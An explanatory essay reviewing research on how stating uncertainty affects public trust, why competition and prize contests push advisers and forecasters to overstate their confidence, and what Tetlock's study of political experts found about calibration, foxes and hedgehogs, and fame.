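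Readers who took the unemployment count for an exact number should trust it a little less after learning that it is an estimate. It is harder to justify trusting the source less, because the source has just told them something true and useful.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a follow-up, again found that an unquantified statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the information more than a range did. The unquantified statement also lowered trust in the source in one of the two studies. The researchers advise against replacing a known range with a general remark that "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

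Words such as "estimated" and "around" did not reduce trust, but in the online experiments they also did not make readers think the number was less certain. Such words therefore don't help a forecaster who wants to convey uncertainty, though they may give a forecaster an excuse if the number turns out to be wrong.

Van der Bles and colleagues randomly varied a real article about unemployment on the BBC website. Some readers saw that the rate had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did. The participants were volunteers who already thought well of the statisticians, and a more hostile audience might react differently. But in an online experiment on migration, opponents of immigration responded to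 the uncertainty in much the same way as supporters, although opponents trusted the figures less to begin with.

Halving or doubling the width of the range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the unemployment figure was. In Gaertig and Simmons's study of preferences, too, a 75% range and a wider 95% range persuaded people equally. If audiences mainly notice that a range is there, a forecaster can seem candid while giving a range that is far too narrow. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people trusted the source slightly more when the stated uncertainty was small than when it was accurate, though trust when it was large did not differ reliably from either.

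Climate predictions are closer to AI risk forecasts, because nobody can check them for decades. Howe and colleagues showed 1,174 American adults a prediction that the sea would rise about four feet over the next century. Adding that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019). Adding only the worst case did not have this benefit.

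Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the effects of rising seas worse "in unpredictable ways". This wiped out the gain, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the four-foot estimate. The result held across parties and levels of education. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe's own account of the study, concludes that too much uncertainty backfires. But some readers may have reacted to what sounded like alarmism, since the storm-surge message added a danger as well as a doubt, and the worst-case message also pointed only towards more danger. Testing a message that sea defences could reduce the damage by an unpredictable amount would help to separate the two explanations.

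Expressing doubts about the evidence itself also seems to reduce trust. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, gave 6,489 people in the UK an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Those who also read that the quality of the evidence was low or uncertain, for example because experts disagreed, trusted the estimate less and used it less in their decisions. People who read that the evidence was good trusted the estimate no more than people who read nothing about its quality. Giving a reason for the quality rating made no difference.

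Readers were right to rely less on weak evidence, but they may have been wrong to assume the evidence was good when they were told nothing about its quality. Because of that assumption, someone whose evidence is weak is better off not saying so, at least until a critic does. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures*, however, maintains that telling people how sure the evidence is does not undermine trust. That fits the results for numerical ranges, but not those of Schneider and colleagues.

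### How people read "likely"

Numbers also have the advantage of being less ambiguous than words. One person may hear "likely" as 60% and another as 85%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tries to prevent this confusion by defining "likely" in its reports as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%.

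In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues tested whether the public in 24 countries, across 17 languages, understands the IPCC's probability phrases. People took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the numerical range appeared next to the phrase, their interpretations moved closer to the official meaning, and they distinguished better between phrases. The pattern was much the same across countries. So scientists who write "very likely" to mean at least 90% will sound less sure than they are unless they add the number.

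Several experts who all say "likely" can produce the opposite error, leaving the audience surer than any of them is. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people who hear "60%" from two forecasters conclude that the chance is about 60%, but people who hear "likely" twice conclude that the event is very likely. Either conclusion can be correct. Suppose the listener starts at 50% and each forecaster has separate evidence that justifies 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. The combined odds are then 9 to 4, which is a probability of 69%. If both forecasters have only read the same article, the probability stays at 60%. The correct conclusion depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which the listener can't infer from whether they used words or numbers.

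People can still misunderstand uncertainty expressed in numbers. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people's beliefs about climate change or gun laws affect which values within a numerical range they consider most plausible. But numbers are definite enough for critics to check, and speakers usually lose little trust by giving them.

### When a confident statement turns out wrong

All the experiments so far measured trust before anyone contradicted the adviser. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, looked at what happens afterwards. In November 2020, they asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60% effective, would significantly reduce infections and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other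 read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine's effectiveness was closer to 40%.

Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group that had heard the certain announcement, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. Willingness also fell further in that group, although the resulting gap was small and not quite statistically significant.

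The true figure of 40% lay outside the cautious speaker's range too, so the cautious announcement protected the speaker even though its range was wrong. But it differed from the confident one in giving a range, explaining why the figure was uncertain and promising less, and the experiment cannot show which of these helped. Batteux and colleagues mention an earlier study in which expressing uncertainty about a vaccine lowered trust from the start, and suggest that its vaguer wording may be the reason. One of its messages was "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be", which is much like Gaertig and Simmons's "I am not sure".

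Kreps and Kriner ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans (*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, 2020). Unlike Batteux and colleagues, they found that playing down uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term. But later reversals in the projections could weaken that gain or reduce trust in science.

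An earlier statement can also make people less responsive to a later, better forecast. In April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the latest official projection of coronavirus deaths, and reminded some of them that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. Those who were reminded were less likely to revise their own estimates in response, and they reported less trust in the government.

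The correction came within minutes in the vaccine experiment and within weeks or months in the pandemic itself. A forecaster who makes a confident claim about the distant future can get any benefit immediately and may retire before the claim is corrected.

### When someone else offers more certainty

In most of these studies the audience heard one fairly neutral source, such as a statistical model or an unnamed report. Nobody argued with it or offered a more definite answer, although someone usually does in public debate.

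The last two of Gaertig and Simmons's 2018 studies asked people to choose between two advisers. When the first gave a flat prediction and the second gave an approximate probability, 82.4% chose the second. When the advisers swapped styles, 16.2% chose the second. More than four in five people therefore preferred the adviser who gave a probability, whichever order the two came in.

That is strong evidence against the idea that people always want certainty. But baseball is an unusually favorable setting for honest advisers, because fans know that the better team often loses, so a flat "will win" sounds naive. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that patients may tolerate less uncertainty and prefer experts who add a clear recommendation. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they also warn that a manager who has already settled on a job candidate may prefer to hear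 that the candidate is "definitely" the best.

A rival can also exaggerate without claiming certainty. In one of the 2018 studies, people liked probabilistic advice more when the probability was larger. The article in INSEAD Knowledge explains that figures such as 73% or 85% seem more informative than figures near 50%, and they are, if the adviser reports them honestly. But an adviser who thinks the Cubs have a 57% chance can say 75%, and benefit both from giving a number and from giving a larger one. The students in Price and Stone's study tended to prefer an adviser who exaggerated by about that much.

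Gaertig and Simmons concluded in 2018 that advisers have no "realistic incentive to be overconfident". That conclusion goes further than their experiments, which compared honest probabilities with flat predictions. They found that an adviser loses nothing by saying "57%" instead of "will win", but they did not test whether the same adviser would gain by exaggerating to "75%".

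## How competition for attention makes advisers overstate their certainty

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports three experiments on how advisers respond to listeners' preference for confidence. The advisers chose how much confidence to express and tried to sell their advice.

### Selling advice

In the first experiment, sellers competed for the same buyers, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* (2009), a blog post that reprints a New Scientist report on the research. Buyers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weight from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. The sellers assigned percentage chances to different weight ranges. In an example from the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, a seller gives a 70% chance to 170–179 pounds and 15% to another range.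 Before choosing, buyers could see how confident each seller was, but not which weights the seller favoured.

More confident sellers found more buyers from the start, and sellers' answers became more precise over the rounds. In the later rounds, buyers tended to avoid sellers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

The second experiment makes it unlikely that sellers grew surer simply because they had practised. Each buyer dealt with a single seller and could either buy that seller's advice or go without. Sellers were still overconfident, and overconfidence still helped them sell, but it no longer increased as the experiment went on. A lone seller only has to sound better informed than the buyer, while a seller with three rivals has to outdo the most confident of them, which gets harder each time one of them exaggerates.

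In the third experiment, competition still led sellers to overstate their certainty, even though some sellers were better than others.

These buyers were more forgiving than Sah and colleagues' participants, perhaps because they had to track four sellers with mixed records instead of one adviser who was always right or always wrong.

### Exaggerating on purpose

Advisers who exaggerate their certainty may do so knowingly, or they may have convinced themselves. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) tried to find out which, and whether advisers stop exaggerating when it loses them business.

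In the first study, 216 online participants predicted whether each of ten stocks would end up above or below a set price, and estimated the chance that they were right, from 50% to 100%. Some did this privately. Each of the others advised a partner, who saw the adviser's confidence and decided whether to buy the prediction. Each sale earned the adviser a ticket in a raffle for $50.

The partner was really a computer program. In the first round, it favoured confident advisers. In later rounds, confidence made no difference if the adviser's last prediction had been right, but if that prediction had been wrong, each extra percentage point of confidence cut the odds of a sale by 5%. At the average adviser's level of success, stating about 14 points less confidence would have raised the chance of the next sale by 11%.

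Advisers were more overconfident than private forecasters, and still were in the tenth round. Private forecasters became less overconfident after a wrong prediction, while advisers showed no sign of doing so, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Ten rounds of noisy feedback may also have been too few to learn from, but outside the laboratory an adviser may wait months or years to find out whether a single prediction was right.

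The extra confidence was modest, at roughly 3 percentage points based on Van Zant's estimate. Participants as a whole were 81% sure on average and right 53% of the time, so most of the overconfidence was there without an audience.

The study also does not show that clients usually punish exaggeration. Van Zant based the program on the choices of 101 earlier participants, but tuned it so that overconfidence would lose advisers business on balance. In Radzevick and Moore's markets, where the buyers were people, overconfidence helped advisers sell.

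The second study tested whether advisers believed their own exaggerations. The 362 participants first advised on five stocks and then judged the same stocks privately, with a payment based on the Brier score that rewarded them for stating their real confidence. Half completed the sentence "There is a ___% chance that I can accurately tell you" whether the stock would be above a given price. They claimed more confidence as advisers than they did in private a few minutes later, so they apparently knew they were exaggerating. The other half stated the chance that the stock itself would be above or below the price, and their public and private answers did not reliably differ.

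Gaertig and Simmons found that listeners treat a speaker's doubt about their own judgment differently from doubt about the event, and advisers seem to respond to this difference too. Van Zant therefore recommends asking an adviser "How likely is this to happen?" rather than "How confident are you that your prediction is accurate?"

In the third study, advisers inflated their confidence only when they were rewarded for sales, which suggests they weren't exaggerating out of kindness to give people a firmer, more useful answer. All 220 people gave advice using the wording about their own accuracy, but only half earned raffle tickets for sales. The other half were, if anything, slightly less confident in public than in private. In a fourth study, 360 people were asked for ranges that were 90% likely to contain a person's weight, but the ranges contained it only 61% of the time. People gave slightly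 narrower ranges in public than in private, but only when looking like an expert could earn them money.

Van Zant also surveyed people who give advice for a living, in fields such as accounting, law, finance and sales. Ninety-four of them described two occasions at work when they had been unsure of their advice. When a client, a bonus or their job depended on seeming expert, 37% said they had deliberately shown more confidence than they could justify, compared with 16% when nothing depended on it. The true figures could be higher because such admissions are embarrassing, although Van Zant used a payment method designed to reward honest answers.

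### Ten forecasters and one prize

Buyers' preference for confidence gives advisers a reason to exaggerate their certainty. A single prize for accuracy can also have this effect, as in MacKay's football contest.

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening. Whoever has the best Brier score on that event wins a prize, and a random draw breaks ties. If all ten say 70%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them switches to 100%, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, so their chance of winning rises to 70%. Their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but the prize depends only on who comes first.

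If nine people say 70%, the tenth can beat them by saying just 71%, provided the event happens. But someone else could then say 72%, and the forecasts would stop rising only at 100%. If all ten say 100%, they tie again at 0.1 each, and anyone who switches to 0% has a 0.3 chance of winning alone, because that is the chance that the event doesn't happen.

The contest can settle down when seven forecasters say "certain" and three say "impossible":

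| Forecaster | Choice | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One of the seven | Stay at 100% | 0.7 ÷ 7 = 0.1 |
| One of the seven | Switch to 0% | 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075 |
| One of the three | Stay at 0% | 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1 |
| One of the three | Switch to 100% | 0.7 ÷ 8 = 0.0875 |
| Anyone | Say 70%, or anything else in between | 0 |

Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*, because nobody can gain by changing their own forecast. An honest forecaster cannot win, since one of the two extreme groups will have a perfect score.

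An outsider would think the ten forecasters disagreed bitterly, even though they all believe the same thing. Their forecasts still average 70%, so someone who heard all ten could work out what they believe. But someone who heard a debate between one forecaster from each camp might reasonably conclude that the odds were even.

Forecasters split between the two sides only when the field is fairly large. If three forecasters all say 100%, each has about a 33% chance of winning the prize, slightly better than the 30% chance from going alone on the other side, so all three exaggerate in the same direction. With four, each has only a 25% chance if they all tie, so one of them does better by switching sides.

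Competing forecasters who disagree can also gain by overstating their certainty. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two people who put an event's chance at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she exaggerates and reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

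Few forecasters care only about winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled people who want both a good score and a better one than their rival's, and found that they should typically still exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Suppose each of the ten forecasters receives £100 minus £100 times their Brier score, and the winner gets an extra £1. Moving from 70% to 71% costs only a penny in expected pay, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. Against nine honest rivals, the same move adds 60p in expected prize money, so even a very small prize can undermine a payment scheme that otherwise rewards honesty.

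Lichtendahl and Winkler also point out that well-calibrated forecasters who compete in this way will look overconfident. A listener who knows how much these forecasters exaggerate can correct for it and reach calibrated conclusions. But the correction depends on knowing the forecasters' incentives, and a listener who applies it to an honest forecaster will make the forecast worse.

Some forecasting contestants choose their entries to maximise their chance of winning a prize. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who built the winning entry in 2017, explained afterwards that he had modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

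### Standing out and fitting in

Economic forecasters often seem to make the opposite mistake and keep their forecasts too close together. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains how both mistakes can happen. In its model, each forecaster knows what everyone expects and has some private evidence. An honest forecast is an average of the two, weighted by how reliable each is.

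Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, but one analyst's own research points to 4%, and the two estimates are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3%. If she is competing with many others for a prize that goes to the closest forecast, she would announce 3.24% under Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula. Moving slightly away from 3% hardly reduces her chance of being right, but it takes her further from the crowd, so she would share the prize with fewer people if she won. Her rivals reason in the same way, so the forecasts spread out.

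Even if no forecaster has private evidence, their forecasts still spread out. When there are very many forecasters, the distribution of their forecasts matches their shared belief about how likely each outcome is, much as the seven-to-three split matches a 70% probability.

Now suppose there is no contest, and the analyst wants clients to think her research is good. If they believe she is honest, they can infer from a forecast of 3% that her evidence pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of about 3%, so that evidence will probably look poor once the official figure comes out. She would rather clients think her evidence pointed to 3%. An honest analyst with that evidence would forecast 2.5%, so she publishes 2.5%, which is closer to the consensus than the 3% she expects.

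Clients who understand this will stop taking her figure at face value, so the trick will no longer work. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that she then cannot credibly pass on everything she knows. In one equilibrium, she says only whether growth will be higher or lower than people expect. Concern for reputation can therefore make forecasts vague without making them overconfident.

Better-informed people have reason to stray further from the consensus, so a forecaster who knows her own ability can signal it by exaggerating how much she disagrees. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite research by Lamont in which older forecasters deviated more from the consensus, perhaps because they had learned how good they were.

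Recent work found that forecast errors rise with the forecasts, so high forecasts tend to be too high. The contest model predicts this pattern, unlike the reputation model. But forecasters who sincerely overrated their own research would produce the same pattern without exaggerating on purpose.

Mitchell and Pearce studied the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*. Their results are consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those who work for financial institutions. An independent consultant probably gains more from the publicity of winning, and has no employer to embarrass. Most forecasters want, to some degree, both to gain publicity and to avoid embarrassment, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines these motives in a single model.

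Public commentary probably resembles the contest model more than the reputation model. Judging the quality of a forecaster's evidence takes effort and data. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that people can remember who came first more easily than how large anyone's errors were.

### Paying for accuracy

The direct remedy is to drop the prize and pay each forecaster for their own accuracy, using a proper scoring rule, so that their payment doesn't depend on what the others say. If the payment is £100 minus £100 times the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects £79 from saying so and £70 from saying 100%.

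Paying for accuracy works even for a single event, because it changes what forecasters expect to earn when they make the forecast. But it only weakly discourages small exaggerations. An adviser who believes 70% but says 80% loses only £1 on average. If each percentage point of confidence also brings in 20p of extra business, 80% is the most profitable forecast. To keep advisers honest, the payment for accuracy has to be large compared with what they gain by sounding sure.

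It also doesn't reduce sincere overconfidence. The participants Van Zant paid according to a Brier-type score were still overconfident in private, though they had no reason to bluff.

Witkowski and colleagues say such payments are rare outside laboratories. A single large prize attracts more attention than thousands of small payments and is simpler to pay. Netflix, for example, offered $1 million for the best prediction of its users' film ratings.

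Forecasters can compete without being rewarded for exaggeration. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, by Kilgour and Gerchak, proposes paying each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of everyone else's. No forecaster can change the others' scores, so each still does best by being honest. The payments add up to zero, so the forecasters can fund the scheme themselves, as in a group bet.

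Witkowski and colleagues adapt this idea to a single prize by using a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. Suppose each of the ten forecasters starts with a 10% chance, which then rises or falls by a tenth of the gap between their Brier score and the others' average. Someone who switches from 70% to 100% now has a 9.1% chance of winning instead of 10%. The drawback is that the result depends largely on luck. With many independent events, the organizers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, and the best forecaster then becomes almost sure to win. This doesn't help much when there is only one event to forecast.

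Bets let a listener test a claim of certainty without setting up a payment scheme. Someone who is certain that an event will happen should be glad to risk £90 to win £10, while someone who privately thinks it is 70% likely would lose £20 on average. The test isn't conclusive, because many sincere people dislike gambling or can't spare the money, and a bluffer may decide that the publicity is worth £20.

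Both remedies weaken as the event gets further away. At 5% interest, £100 due in twenty years is worth about £38 today, so the £9 that a forecaster loses on average by saying "certain" instead of 70% is worth only about £3.40. Bettors also have to trust each other to pay decades later, and nobody could collect on a correct forecast of human extinction.

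## What Tetlock's study of political experts found about confidence, fame and accuracy

Public forecasters rarely have to answer for old predictions, because hardly anyone records them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock recorded experts' predictions for nearly twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007).

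### How Tetlock scored the experts

Most questions offered three possible outcomes. For example, a government could lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election; economic growth could be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

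That probably explains why writers give two sizes for the study. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, mention "some 28,000 predictions". Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450, so the smaller figure seems to be the number of questions answered and the larger one the number of probabilities given.

Tetlock's experts took part anonymously, so they had no clients or viewers to impress, and any overconfidence they showed was probably sincere. Van Zant's advisers, by contrast, exaggerated when they had something to sell.

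Tetlock scored the experts separately on calibration and on *discrimination*, which is how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't (much the same as resolution). The experts did badly on calibration. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. According to a review of *Superforecasting* in the Iowa City Public Library's catalogue, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and 27% of their "sure things" did not.

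Tetlock also compared the experts with other people and with mechanical methods. The table combines accounts from Collins, from Gardner and Tetlock, and from LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, which has the same title as the book, *Expert Political Judgment*.

| Compared with | How the average expert did |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes (the "chimp") | Slightly better |
| Professionals forecasting outside their own field | About the same |
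| Berkeley undergraduates | Much better |
| A simple rule that predicted more of the same | Slightly worse |
| Formal statistical models | Much worse |

### The chimpanzee

The best-known summary of the study is that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. Tetlock recalls in *Superforecasting*, written with Gardner, that he had used the image himself and didn't mind the joke at first.

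But the "chimp" is a better forecaster than it sounds. It gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third, and because exactly one of them always happens, it is perfectly calibrated. A chimp that threw a dart and declared whichever outcome it hit to be certain would be very overconfident. Its average Brier score over the three outcomes would be 0.44 (lower is better), against 0.22 for the chimp that always says one third.

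An expert can know more than the cautious chimp and still lose to it. Suppose she correctly judges that the three outcomes have chances of 50%, 25% and 25%. On average, she will score 0.21 and narrowly win if she reports those chances, but score 0.25 and lose if she exaggerates them to 80%, 10% and 10%. So experts who do poorly against the chimp may know very little, or they may know something and overstate it.

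People who repeat the joke seldom mention the undergraduates, or that the experts' accuracy depended on how far ahead they were forecasting. Tetlock and Gardner write that experts beat chance most easily on questions about the next year, and fell towards chance three to five years out. Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock made the experts look worse than they are by asking hard questions and offering only plausible answers. Experts got no credit for ruling out absurd outcomes, such as the economy growing by a million per cent. Easier questions would presumably have put the experts further ahead of chance, but would not have helped them much against the rule that predicted more of the same.

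Specialists did beat generalists at predicting which countries would become nuclear powers, though not at predicting changes to national borders. These results come from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. The samples were small, and the researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

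Michael Gove, who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, relied on a cruder version of the finding when he cited the book as a reason to doubt the experts on the other side. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock calls that a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

### Foxes and hedgehogs

There was a large difference between two kinds of expert that the average did not show. Style of thinking separated good forecasters from bad ones, while ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not. Tetlock took his names for the two styles from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who found them in an ancient Greek saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. *Hedgehogs* explain most events with a single theory, such as one about free markets or environmental collapse. *Foxes* borrow ideas from many sources and change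 their minds more readily. According to Gardner and Tetlock, hedgehogs say "moreover" and call things certain or impossible, while foxes say "however" and "maybe".

Foxes, the experts who drew on many ideas, had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea. Foxes did slightly better than a baseline that gave every outcome equal probability, and sometimes slightly better than a rule that predicted more of the same. Hedgehogs did worse than the equal-probability baseline. Even the most foxlike experts did much worse than the statistical models.

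Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, where one would expect knowledge to help most. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that these experts used their knowledge selectively, "to justify increasingly extreme predictions". They also predicted change too often, and those with extreme views did worse than moderates.

Foxes learned more from their mistakes. Tetlock calculated how much experts should change their minds after an outcome, given the odds they had stated beforehand. When a forecast failed, foxes changed their minds 59% as much as they should have, and hedgehogs 19%. For example, if a failure should have lowered an expert's confidence in a theory from 90% to 60%, a typical fox would have gone down to about 72% and a typical hedgehog to about 84%. When a forecast came true, hedgehogs changed their minds 80% as much as they should have, and foxes 60%. Because hedgehogs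 learned about four times as readily from successes as from failures, they could grow more confident even when their record was mixed.

Open-mindedness has drawbacks too. Tetlock asked experts about the break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then as many detailed scenarios. The scenario probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among the foxes, apparently because imagining each story in detail made it more believable. After the foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

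Hedgehogs are also more useful as a group than individually. Collins reports that the average of all their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors cancelled out. Tschoegl, who used to write forecasts of the Japanese economy for fund managers, suggests that his clients in effect consulted four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one, and averaged the six. Someone watching two hedgehogs argue on television could also average their forecasts, though I doubt many viewers do.

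### What the book found about fame

In Tetlock's study, thinking style consistently separated better forecasters from worse ones, while more famous experts had only a modest tendency to do worse. A second popular version of the study, CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006), wrongly reported that Tetlock had found "but one consistent differentiator: fame", and overstated the tendency by saying that the more famous experts were, the worse they did.

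Tetlock found that more "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = .37) and less in the limelight (r = .28). The r value measures the strength of a relationship, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect one. Stafforini quotes the passage, which is on page 63 of Tetlock's book.

A correlation of .28 is not much use for judging individuals. Suppose the experts were split in half by how balanced their thinking was, and separately by how famous they were. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 59% of the more balanced thinkers would be in the less famous half, compared with 41% of the less balanced thinkers. Someone who used fame to guess which half an expert's thinking fell in would be right 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

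LeCompte reports that the book also found a positive correlation between overconfidence and media prominence. So Menand had better support when he described, in the *New Yorker* review *Everybody's an Expert*, a tendency for better-known experts to be less reliable. But overconfidence is only one part of accuracy, and the study cannot show how accurately any particular celebrity forecasts, because its experts were anonymous volunteers. Tetlock and Gardner point out that nobody has rigorously tested the forecasts of the *New York Times* columnist Tom Friedman, for instance, so his fans and critics can offer only opinions about his accuracy.

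Tetlock writes that causation "surely flows in both directions". Overconfident experts may be more quotable, and they may also seek attention. Appearing on television every week might also make people surer of their opinions. The correlations can't distinguish between these three explanations.

### How confident pundits stay on air

Tetlock asks readers of Knowledge at Wharton to imagine choosing between two experts for a television show. One is convinced that fundamentalists will seize power in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years, and has a story about how. The other describes forces that threaten the regime and forces that protect it, and concludes that things will probably stay as they are. The first expert makes better television, but coups are rare, so without special evidence the second forecast is the better bet. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that producers also like to set a liberal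 hedgehog against a conservative one and "let the sparks fly".

People tend to remember well-known experts' best predictions longer than their worst. They remember that Winston Churchill saw the danger of Nazi Germany as early as 1933, but fewer remember that he opposed Indian self-government just as adamantly and once compared Gandhi to Hitler. According to Tetlock, hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous fifty years, even though they were less accurate than foxes overall.

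Experts also explained their misses to Tetlock by saying that the event had almost happened, that it would happen soon, or that some outside shock had interfered. Some of these excuses must be valid, since even good forecasts sometimes miss. But hardly any of the experts thought a near miss should excuse a rival. Tetlock rescored the forecasts to give credit for near misses, harder questions and bold predictions that proved correct. Hedgehogs caught up with foxes only when he made implausibly large allowances for near misses.

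Another excuse is that overestimating a danger was "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry. That can be a good reason to take precautions, but not to inflate the probability.

### Confidence and followers on Twitter

Producers may book confident guests because viewers prefer them, or they may book them even though viewers would rather hear someone else. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, studied this question on Twitter, where people choose whom to follow.

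Smith and Wooten collected more than a billion tweets that mentioned baseball teams or their cities around the time of the 2012 playoffs, and their software picked out 1.6 million predictions. It judged confidence by the strength of the wording, so "the Bears will destroy the Dogs" counted as confident and "the Bears will beat the Dogs" did not. They classed people who claimed sports expertise as professional pundits if Twitter had verified their accounts, and as amateurs if it had not. Professionals were right 47% of the time and amateurs 45%, according to press coverage that Shannon (2013) reposted in *for pundits its better to be confident*.

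Smith and Wooten then estimated how the number of followers varied with accuracy and confidence, controlling for the account's age, how often its owner tweeted and similar factors.

| | Extra followers for getting every game right | Extra followers for always sounding confident |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.5% | Almost 17% |
| Amateurs | 7% | Almost 20% |

Amateurs have no producer or editor to please, so Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confidence comes from the public. Their figures suggest that confidence can attract an audience without help from producers, but producers may still favor it even more strongly than the public does.

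The comparison with accuracy is weaker than it looks in the table. One of the professionals, Mike Greenberg, made 13 predictions and got 15% of them right. Someone guessing 13 games by coin toss would typically finish about 14 percentage points away from 50%, so a few weeks of results are very weak evidence of skill. Followers who care a great deal about skill may still have no reason to respond to a lucky run in October.

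Causation may also run the other way. Most pundits had built their following long before these playoffs, and a large audience may encourage people to write more forcefully. "Destroy" is also livelier than "beat" as well as more confident, and sports fans on Twitter may just want to be entertained. That would explain why Gaertig and Simmons's participants, who stood to earn money from good advice about games, were happy with a plain "57%".

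### Calling the crash

If people remember hits and forget misses, one spectacular success can make a forecaster famous. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success may be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. Those who overreact to whatever has caught their attention predict them often, so they are more likely to be among the few who are right.

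In a made-up example, a market crashes in one year out of twenty. Of 100 forecasters, 20 are reckless and predict a crash in half of all years, whatever the evidence. The other 80 are careful and predict one only when the signs are strong, which happens before 10% of crash years and 1% of normal years.

| | 80 careful forecasters | 20 reckless forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Number predicting a crash, in a crash year | 8 | 10 |
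| Number predicting a crash, in a normal year | About 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a prediction of a crash is right | 34% | 5% |

When the crash comes, 18 forecasters can say they predicted it, and 10 of them are reckless. A journalist who interviews one of the 18 at random will probably get a reckless one, even though four in five of all forecasters are careful. A careful forecaster's warning is worth about seven times as much as a reckless one's, so the journalist should ask how often the person has predicted a crash before.

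The result depends on how hard the event is to foresee. If careful forecasters could predict most crashes, predicting one correctly would suggest good judgment.

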